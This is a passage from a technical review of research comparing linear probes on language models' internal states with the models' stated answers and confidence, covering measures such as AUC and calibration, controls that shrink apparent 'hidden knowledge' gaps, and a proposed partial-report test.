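A relative gap depends heavily on the baseline. The same difference of 0.3 would be a relative gap of 100 per cent if the output probabilities had given a K of 0.3. Random scores without ties would give a K of 0.5 on average, so a K of 0.6 is a weaker result than it may sound.

The earlier question about who makes the Volvo B58 bus shows how much the choice of output score matters. It had two correct and four incorrect candidates, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of writing them put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about each answer got five right, and the probe got all eight. But the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", only a 0.465 probability of being correct. A probe can therefore have a perfect K, which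 requires only the right order, while rating every candidate as more likely wrong than right.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

For the main study, Gekhman and colleagues took facts from Wikidata about who someone's spouse is, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these because each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. For every question they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. They added the recorded answer for the 64 per cent of questions where it hadn't appeared. Another language model then marked the answers, so that a correct answer in different words still counted.

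For every model and every type of fact, the probe had a higher average K than all three output scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of "True". On average, the probe's K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best output score, with gaps of 14 per cent for Llama, 48 per cent for Mistral and 57 per cent for Gemma. A smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, found a gap of 12.5 per cent.

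The candidate answers came mostly from the models' own samples, which biases the comparison against the first two output scores. A correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples will usually have a lower probability than wrong answers that did. This isn't a serious problem for the headline figure, because the best output score in every case was the probability of "True", which doesn't measure how likely the model is to generate an answer.

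The gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured could be too small or too large. They call it a lower bound because someone might find a better internal score than a linear probe, which would widen it. But their definition requires a comparison with every possible output score, and they tried three, so a better way of asking the model could narrow the gap.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9 per cent of all questions, or about one in six of those where sampling had failed. Luck is a poor explanation if there are many candidates, since a random score would rank the correct answer above twenty distinct wrong ones only once in 21 attempts. The 9 per cent figure fell to 7.2 per cent under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct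 answer a probability below 0.01.

Gekhman and colleagues say that in these cases the model "perfectly knows" an answer that it practically never generates. "Recognises" would be a safer word, because the probe read a state that the model computed after the researchers supplied the answer. Still, the result means that even very extensive sampling can miss an answer that a probe can identify from the model's internal states.

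The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2 per cent of questions on average, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent if the candidates had always included the correct answer. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, only one percentage point, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. K measures how well a score ranks all the correct wordings above all the wrong answers, whereas choosing a correct answer only requires one correct wording to rank first.

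### Numbers, forecasts and grades

Other researchers have measured gaps for reports other than short factual answers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked language models to complete sentences with statistics about regions and companies, such as the population of Orange County in 2019. They compared the number the language model wrote with an estimate from a linear model trained on the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt. For US counties, the training and test data came from different US states. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B as rank correlations with the true figures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

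| Statistic | Model's text | Linear model on internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The linear model's estimates from the internal states tended to be more accurate than the written answers for less common statistics. For well-known ones, the written answers were as good or slightly better, and they gave the exact population of many counties, which the linear model did not. A reasoning model that wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer didn't close the gap, and was not consistently more accurate than a similar model that wrote a median of eight.

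Fifty labelled examples were enough for the linear model to beat the language model's written answers on nearly every statistic. Buckmann and colleagues also found a method that needed no true figures for the target statistic. They trained a neural network on true figures for other statistics and the language model's written guesses for the target. The network's estimates beat those guesses by 7.2 percentage points on average, so the guesses, though inaccurate, contained enough signal to help extract better information from the model's internal states.

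But a state can contain information that predicts a statistic without containing an estimate of it. For most of the statistics on US firms, the linear model predicted as well when the prompt named only the firm as when it also named the statistic. It could apparently predict a firm's profitability from general features of the firm, even when the prompt didn't mention profits.

In forecasting, the size of the gap depends on what researchers measure. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. It reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's internal states whether the answer would turn out right. The probe and the stated probability ranked right answers above wrong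 ones equally well, each with an AUC of about 0.76.

The gap was in calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual success rates. When the model stated a confidence of about 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and at 75 per cent it was right only 44 per cent of the time. Sarfati and colleagues summarise such errors by sorting the forecasts into bins by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy:

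$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. This expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. So the stated probabilities were overconfident, but the probe found no additional information about which forecasts were better.

Two general-purpose models did worse at reporting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102, while the stated probability had an AUC of 0.691 and a calibration error of 0.255. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe also ranked forecasts better than the stated probability on the full test set. When the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written its answer while reasoning, the ranking advantage was no longer statistically clear, but the probe was still much better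 calibrated.

Training can improve a model's reports. On competition mathematics problems, a probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a confidence score computed from the model's token probabilities. After the model was trained to improve both its answers and its stated confidence, the AUC rose to 0.929 for the probe and 0.865 for the confidence score. The trained model's stated confidence, once rescaled, was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

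Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning first. When its answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's output distribution, which they call "genuine ignorance". The results from Gekhman and colleagues give reason to doubt that label, because an answer can be practically absent from a model's outputs and still get a probe's highest score. A probe is therefore needed to tell ignorance from hidden knowledge.

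Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models on medical claims whose supporting evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the claim's last token identified the right grade for 47.0 per cent of claims in the median model. When asked to state the grade, six models gave no usable answers, and the rest had a median accuracy of 22.2 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Including eight worked examples in the prompt did not help.

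These percentages exaggerate the probe's success. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 per cent and beaten the typical probe. The probe could learn from its training data how common each grade was, but the models had no such data.

Ranking measures give a fairer comparison. The probe's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, compared with about zero for the model's stated grades. The probe's median AUC was 0.718, though Tayebi Arasteh found that its signal came largely from the claims' vocabulary.

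About 96 per cent of the grades came from sorting clinical trials into three bands by an automatic score for risk of bias. A model asked to rate the strength of the evidence could not know the cutoffs between these bands, which partly explains why it failed to state the grade.

### The right option and the chosen option

Multiple-choice questions simplify the comparison because the probe and the model choose from the same short list. Park, Pyun and Jo trained two linear probes on the same internal states, taken just before the model gave its answer, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025; ICML 2026). The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose.

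The gap was largest on tests of truthfulness and bias. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.7 per cent of questions correctly and the knowledge probe 76.3 per cent. On questions about age stereotypes, the figures were 59.9 and 89.1 per cent. In about half of the stereotype questions, the correct option is that the text does not give enough information to answer. Llama rarely chose this option, whereas the probe was trained on examples where this option was often correct. On reasoning tests, the probe was 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than Llama.

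On most tests of factual knowledge, the gap was close to zero, even when the model got many questions wrong. Llama correctly answered only 54.7 per cent of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and the knowledge probe added 0.2 points. The probe agreed with the model's choice on 91 per cent of these questions, so it reproduced most of the model's mistakes despite being trained on the correct answers. If the states contained better answers to those questions, a linear probe at this position couldn't find them.

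This seems to conflict with the large gaps Gekhman and colleagues found for facts, but the tests differ. Gekhman and colleagues asked about obscure facts with many possible answers, and their probe scored each proposed answer separately. Park and colleagues gave the model a few options and counted only the top choice, which can stay the same even when the ranking improves a great deal.

Park and colleagues then compared the directions in the internal state that the two probes used. Each probe has one set of weights per option, and together these define a subspace, a small set of directions within the state. The angle between two subspaces is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. On three tests with large gaps, the average angle was between 60° and 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in the later ones, about the angle expected for random directions.

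Across eight tests, larger angles went with larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant. This correlation is not very surprising, because two linear probes that read the same states and often disagree must weight them differently. An edit to Llama's internal states gives better evidence that these directions affect the answer. The edit made the prediction probe's scores follow the knowledge probe's, and it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to as much as 73.5 per cent.

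## Checking that the gap is real

A probe can outperform a model's answers even if the model has little unreported knowledge. The cut-off between two answers may be in the wrong place, or the probe may be picking up something other than the model's own judgment. Each possibility can be controlled for, and in many cases the controls together remove much of the gap.

### When the output scores already contain the answer

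Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion. The model had to say in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. The 600 problems used 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each problem appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with a conclusion that a single edit had made invalid. Most edits turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. A few only rearranged the words, for example by swapping "module" and "application".

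The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that a program had generated using fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options in the question made no difference.

A linear probe on the model's internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30, so each test used a structure absent from the training data. The probe classified 89.8 per cent of the conclusions correctly. This looks like a gap of 40 percentage points between what the model represents and what it reports.

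The researchers then ranked the same trials by the margin, the output score of YES minus that of NO. With no probe and no training, the margin had an AUC of 0.887. It was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero on every trial. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the model answers YES whenever the margin $m(x)$ is positive. The repair is to replace zero with a fitted cut-off $\tau$:

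$$\text{answer YES if } m(x) > \tau, \text{ and NO otherwise}$$

With $\tau$ at about 2.93, again fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, accuracy rose from 50 to 81.0 per cent. A cut-off at the median margin did just as well, and it requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. Changing the cut-off therefore closed 31 of the 40 points without any access to the internal states.

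Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9 per cent, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have shifted the margins far more than they improved the model's judgment. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent, about the same as the probe's. No cut-off on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the written reasoning probably added computation.

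Villuri and colleagues repeated the test with five models and 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). This is partly a mathematical consequence, because a model whose margins are nearly all on one side of zero gives nearly the same answer every time. More informatively, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did within each model. Changing the prompt mostly moved the margins up or down together.

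Another 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as answers, such as "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round. The model had separated the two kinds of conclusion but attached the letters backwards, an error that moving the cut-off can't fix.

Qwen3-8B had a different problem, which was that it didn't always answer YES or NO. Its replies were right only 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.2 per cent for the 4B model, even though its margin had an AUC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. In 113 of the 1,200 trials, its reply contained neither word, and the researchers marked those replies as wrong. When they allowed it only those two words, it was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Comparing the probe with the free-form replies would therefore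 have made a formatting failure look like hidden knowledge.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why. They distinguish three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off or a few worked examples |
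| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the internal states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

"Concealed" means that the model has computed a verdict, but in a direction that the output scores for YES and NO do not reflect. It doesn't imply any intention. "Absent" means that a linear probe found nothing more than the margin did, though a different kind of decoder might.

They tested the diagnoses on a second task, in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model had to say whether the ant ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. A probe that saw only the position performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.500.

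Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to all of these questions. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had an AUC of 0.581, a result that Villuri and colleagues diagnose as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The result for short paths fits their main conclusion less well than they suggest. The model could only partly solve this problem, and the margin between its YES and NO scores had an AUC 0.087 above chance, compared with 0.204 above chance for the probe. The margin therefore contained less than half of the probe's signal, whereas in the logic task it contained more than four-fifths.

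In the larger models, the probe beat the margin on the logic task by only about 0.01 in AUC, but this advantage was not purely noise. Qwen3-4B got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4 per cent of these. The probe also got about 30 trials wrong that the model had got right, so its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 95.0 per cent compared with 93.2.

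A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the 40 per cent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores, and moving every score by the same amount does not change that order. A badly placed cut-off could, however, explain part of the gaps in accuracy. For Park and colleagues' age-stereotype questions, this could be tested by adding a separate fitted number to Llama's output score for each answer option. Any gap that remained would not be explained by Llama's tendency to avoid the answer that the text did not give enough information.

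### Which output scores to count

The margin uses two output scores from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens, and the other scores also contain information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much. They showed vision-language models an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes to recover details the question had not mentioned.

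One such detail was whether an everyday photograph had a person in it, when the model had been asked about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the internal states was right 94 per cent of the time, while a probe on the scores for "Yes" and "No" was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With about 70 of the highest output scores, accuracy rose to 73 per cent, and with several hundred it rose to 92 per cent. Many commercial services return at most the top 20 scores for each reply. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated that limit, accuracy was between 52 and 58 per cent.

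The complete list of output scores will usually retain everything that a linear probe could find in the final state. The output scores are $W_U h_L$, and the vocabulary is far larger than the state. If no column of $W_U$ is redundant, some matrix $W_U^{+}$ undoes the multiplication, and any linear probe $w$ on the final state can be rewritten as a weighted sum of output scores:

$$w^\top h_L = (w^\top W_U^{+})(W_U h_L)$$

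The claim that information is "in the output scores" means little if it refers to the whole vocabulary. An unrelated word may score slightly higher when the photograph contains a person, but that doesn't mean the model has reported the person. The useful comparison is with the scores of the words that would answer the question, which is why Villuri and colleagues' margin is a good baseline.

### When the probe does the work itself

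A probe that can read the two numbers in an addition problem might learn to add them itself. Its success would then not be evidence that the language model had computed the sum.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task in 2019. To check a probe that identifies nouns and verbs from a model's internal states, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model can't have learned the made-up labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe is accurate but not selective, it may have learned the real task by memorising words too.

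This check requires the same words to appear in both training and the test. Most questions in a test of knowledge appear only once, so a probe has no way to predict random labels for new ones. Villuri and colleagues did shuffle the labels of their logic problems, and their probe's result was far outside the range produced by shuffled labels. That rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the reasoning.

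*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) compared layers of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers gave the model problems such as "327+471=", chosen so that it got half of them wrong, and recorded its internal state at the equals sign. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the deeper layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

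If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded wherever they could read the two numbers. Small neural-network probes could read those numbers at layer 5, with accuracies from 88 to 100 per cent for the individual digits, but the same kind of probe could not predict the sum well until much deeper layers. The model must therefore have done at least some of the work in between. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than that the states contain a clean copy of it. This reading is reasonable, and if it is correct, "the model knows the sum" is too strong a description.

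The logic task shows a similar pattern across layers, with the probe's AUC at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result because the probe read only one position, and the early states there may not yet have contained the premises. The probe would then have had nothing to derive the answer from. Sun and colleagues ruled this out for addition by showing that both numbers were readable.

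### When the probe reads the wording or the question

Valid and invalid conclusions can differ in ways unrelated to the premises. To test for this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and trained a new probe on the resulting states. Its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Substituting the premises of another problem gave 0.828. Much of the original signal must therefore have come from the conclusions alone, perhaps because a sentence with an added "not" sounds less plausible.

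How much the premises helped the probe depended greatly on the type of edit. When the researchers made a conclusion invalid by adding a negation, the probe without premises still had an AUC of 0.933. When they swapped two roles, such as by changing "the auditor paid the supplier" to "the supplier paid the auditor", that probe's AUC fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises had an AUC of 0.915. These role swaps best support the claim that the model checked the conclusion against the premises.

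The problem was worse when the models wrote their own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues described each answer with ten visible features, such as its length, format and completeness. A classifier using only these features predicted whether a 4B model's answer was correct with an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the internal states. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, and these errors were visible in the text.

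Poor marking can also create a false signal. The researchers counted 15.7 per cent of answers as correct when they checked for the right keywords, but only 5.5 per cent when two stronger language models did the marking. Keyword marks depend partly on wording, so a probe can predict them by detecting wording rather than correctness.

A probe that reads the model's state before the model has written anything may be picking up only features of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) points out that many tests combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended. A probe can then predict errors by detecting a recent year. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and compared the probe with classifiers given only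 the question's words, length, subject, expected difficulty and any year it mentioned.

For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the internal states predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, and it did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. The gains were within the variation between test runs, and the method slightly favours the probe because it takes the best result from 29 layers.

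The results for Llama 3.2 3B were very different. On two standard sets of general-knowledge questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points. It also worked well when Kazei trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the documentation for the other two models describes nothing similar. This could explain the difference, although a comparison of three models can't establish it. The question-only classifiers also had no access to the model's confidence, which could account for some of the probe's advantage on Llama.

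Gekhman and colleagues' measure compares only answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't inflate it, but the wording of the answers can. In the Volvo B58 example, a program that picked the answer sharing the most words with the question would have chosen "Volvo Buses", as the probe did.

### When the probe reads the model's confidence

A model tends to be less confident when it is about to make a mistake, and its output scores usually show this. A probe may detect the same lack of confidence at an earlier stage. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's success confidence explains. The probe predicted how badly a model would guess the next token of a Wikipedia article. This target is broader than the truth of an answer, but the same control for confidence would apply to both.

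The control is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related once a third has been taken into account. If $p$ is the probe's score, $e$ the model's error and $c$ its confidence, then

$$r_{pe \cdot c} = \frac{r_{pe} - r_{pc}\, r_{ec}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pc}^2)(1 - r_{ec}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the error and −0.6 with confidence, and the error correlates at −0.7 with confidence. The partial correlation between the probe's score and the error, controlling for confidence, is then only about 0.14, because most of the probe's information about the error is already available from confidence.

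Carmichael used the same idea with rank correlations, controlling for the probability of the model's most likely next token and the overall size of its internal state. For GPT-2, an early and very small model, these controls lowered the probe's correlation with the error from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for how widely GPT-2 spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens lowered the correlation to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3 per cent of the correlation on average, with a range from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent.

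The strength of the remaining signal depended on the model, and larger models did not always have a stronger one. Among the Pythia models, which were trained uniformly for comparison, three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too weak to count. Six other Pythia configurations had values between 0.21 and 0.38. The signal appeared in the 1B version of Llama but not in the 3B and 8B versions.

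Kazei's largest margin was for a 3B Llama model. Kazei's and Carmichael's results are compatible, because Kazei's baselines used only information about the question, while Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence. But together they give some reason to suspect that Llama's advantage in Kazei's test came partly from confidence that its output scores would also have shown.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the controls into one baseline, which used the question, the text and format of the answer, the model's output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They measured how well this baseline detected errors, then added the internal states and measured again. They used two computer security tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue number of a weakness or an attack technique from its description, and an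 invented number counted as an error. The other was multiple choice. The table gives the AUC for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Baseline | Internal states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

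The internal states detected errors better in the recall task, but they added far less there because the baseline was already close to perfect. The baseline did so well partly because the same invented catalogue numbers appeared in both the training and test data. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUC of 0.9826.

The largest gain shrank when Li and colleagues improved the baseline. At first, the baseline included only the text of the option the model chose, but Llama often added an explanation. When they included the full reply, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen's gain barely changed, because Qwen usually replied with a single letter.

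The gains look more alike when divided by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. With the fuller baseline for multiple choice, adding the internal states closed 14 to 17 per cent of that distance in all four cases. Two models and two tasks from one field are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that the internal states contained extra information even where the raw gain was tiny.

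### When another model's states work as well

If a probe on Llama's internal states can predict which questions Qwen will get right, then the success of a similar probe on Qwen's own states is weak evidence of anything private to Qwen. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal states of either that model or another one as it read the question.

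On the full test sets, probes on Llama's and Qwen's own states predicted each model's success no better than probes on the best other model's states. Gemma's own states had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may simply have contained more information about the questions. No model's own states had an advantage on mathematics.

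One explanation is that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts well whether Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

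On these questions, each model's own states had a small advantage for facts. When the outside observers also included a larger Qwen model, the advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers. It was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from each model's attempt to recall the fact. Each model's own states still had no advantage for mathematics, and on one set of school-level problems the other models' states usually did better.

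This test is biased in favour of a model's own states. On questions where the two models' results differ, any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma will succeed leads to a wrong prediction for Qwen. The true advantage for facts may therefore be smaller than the measured one, but it is unlikely to be zero, because Gemma's states could only cause these wrong predictions if they held information specific to Gemma. The bias also makes the absence of an advantage in mathematics more convincing, since the test would tend to exaggerate any advantage.

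A probe that works across models can still be detecting something real. If every model finds a question hard for the same reason, each may represent that difficulty without mentioning it. But difficulty is a property of the question, so an investigator who wants evidence of what one model privately knows needs to show that other models' states don't provide the same information.

### When the probe tracks recall instead of truth

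The last possibility is that a probe detects whether a model is recalling something it learned, true or false. Recall usually coincides with truth, because models recall more true things than false ones. But a model that has learned a misleading association can recall something false. For example, it might give the city where a scientist spent her career as her birthplace, because her name and the city often appear together.

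Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, compared errors based on learned associations with answers the model made up without relevant knowledge. The made-up answers formed a distinct cluster in the internal states, so detectors could find them. The errors based on learned associations overlapped heavily with correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall.

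This limits what a probe's average score can show. If most errors in a test are inventions, a probe that only detects recall will look as if it detects truth. Servedio et al. (2025) similarly criticize many studies for testing probes on artificial true and false statements, which gives little idea of how well the probes would work on text that a model writes itself. Probes are least likely to help with confident errors based on a familiar association, which may be the most damaging errors for a user.

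### What to check, and how much survives

An investigator who finds a probe-report gap can run these checks:

1. Compare AUC with AUC. If the comparison uses accuracy, fit a cut-off to the output scores first.
2. Count replies that contain no usable answer separately from wrong ones.
3. Train the same probe with the question removed, or with a different question in its place.
4. Put the question, the answer's text and the model's confidence into one baseline, and measure what the internal states add.
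5. Find a layer where the probe can read the inputs, and check whether it can already produce the answer there.
6. Train a probe on another model's states, and test both probes where the models' results differ.
7. Test the probe on errors that come from familiar but misleading associations.

Few studies have run more than two or three of these checks. In those that have, the largest gaps between a probe and a model's plain answers mostly came from problems with the cut-off or the reply format. The remaining gap is usually a few hundredths in AUC, which is too consistent to dismiss but much smaller than phrases like "the model knows the answer" suggest.

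Two results suggest that the remainder is sometimes larger. On the short ant paths, most of the probe's signal was missing from the margin, even though the task ruled out clues in the wording. The other is the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, which neither a bad cut-off nor question difficulty can explain. It is the best evidence for a large gap, but the case is not settled, because no one has yet compared it with a baseline built from the answers' wording or a probe on another model's states. Nearly all of this work also used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the probe's advantage on the logic task was smaller in larger models, so these figures are a poor guide to the most capable systems.

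## Asking about one part at a time

So far, the evidence for gaps has come from comparing a model's report with a probe. A partial-report test needs no probe. It compares a report in which the model must cover all the material with one in which it must cover only a single item from that material, picked at random.

### Building the test

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model many items. For example, a passage might list 40 invented people, each with a home city drawn at random from the same five.
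2. Ask the model to report everything within a length limit, and count the items it gets right.
3. In separate runs on the same passage, ask about one person chosen at random, and offer the five cities as options.
4. Correct the accuracy of these answers for guessing, and multiply by the number of items.

To correct for guessing, suppose the model can report a proportion $p$ of the items when asked and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess is right with probability $c$, the model's accuracy is $a = p + (1-p)c$. Solving for $p$ and multiplying by the number of items, $N$, gives

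$$\text{available items} = N \times \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

In an invented example, a 30-word limit leaves room for about 15 people, and the model gets 12 right in its full report. Asked one question at a time, it is right 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The estimate is therefore 40 × (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 20 people, eight more than in the full report. The same accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50 per cent, would imply only eight people. Scaling up to 40 people also magnifies sampling error. With 400 cued runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 22 people.

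The formula assumes that the model either has an item or has no information about it. A model that could rule out two of the five cities for every person, but could not narrow the choice further, would be right a third of the time and would appear to have nearly seven items.

The length limit might also explain the eight extra items. In Sperling's experiment the limit came from the subjects themselves, but here the investigator imposes it and can test this explanation by raising it. If the model then lists 20 people correctly, it only lacked space. If it still gets 12 right, single questions recover content that the full report loses.

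### The rereading problem

The main difficulty is that the model still has the material when the question arrives, because attention gives it access to its states for every earlier word. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and compares it with a second list, called a key, at each earlier position. The better the match, the more the current position takes in from a third list at that earlier position, called a value.

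In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare this to human recall, with the query as the cue, the keys as an index and the values as the stored content. They tested the comparison by swapping these parts between prompts of equal length. When they swapped only the values, models tended to answer as if they had been given the other prompt.

A correct answer to a cued question therefore can't show by itself whether the model worked it out before or after the question came. The timing hardly matters for a person's home city, which the passage states, but it does matter for whether the person lives on the coast, which the model has to work out from the city.

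There is direct evidence that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, reread the image as they answer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model wrote a series of letters, separated by commas, about the panels of an image, while the researchers stopped some of its tokens from attending to the image. The next answer stayed the same in 91.4 per cent of cases when they blocked only the latest answer token, but in just 18.2 per cent when they also blocked the comma after it. So the model usually didn't have its next answer ready in the text it had already processed, and it had to attend to the image again.

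The simplest remedy is to run the test with the question before the material as well as after it. A question at the start can change how the model processes each item, unlike one at the end. If the model does better with the question first, it works out some content only when it knows what to look for. If it does equally well both ways, it didn't need to know the question in advance, but it could still have reread the material afterwards. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studies prompts that put the question before an image, so the ordering itself isn't new, but using the comparison to estimate how many items a model had ready appears not to have been tried yet. The question may also affect what the model can report, since there is evidence that it changes what enters the J-space, the small set of internal directions that dispose a model to say particular words.

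An investigator can also remove the source and keep only the cached states. Software that runs language models usually saves the keys and values from earlier positions in a cache, so a model can continue from the cache alone. Frontera Del Valle (2026) did this with images in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*. This helps only a little, because the cache still has the keys and values for every part of the image, and the model attends to them just as it would if the image were still in the prompt.

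The strongest remedy is to stop later positions from attending to the source. A model turns its match scores $s_j$ into attention weights with the softmax function:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

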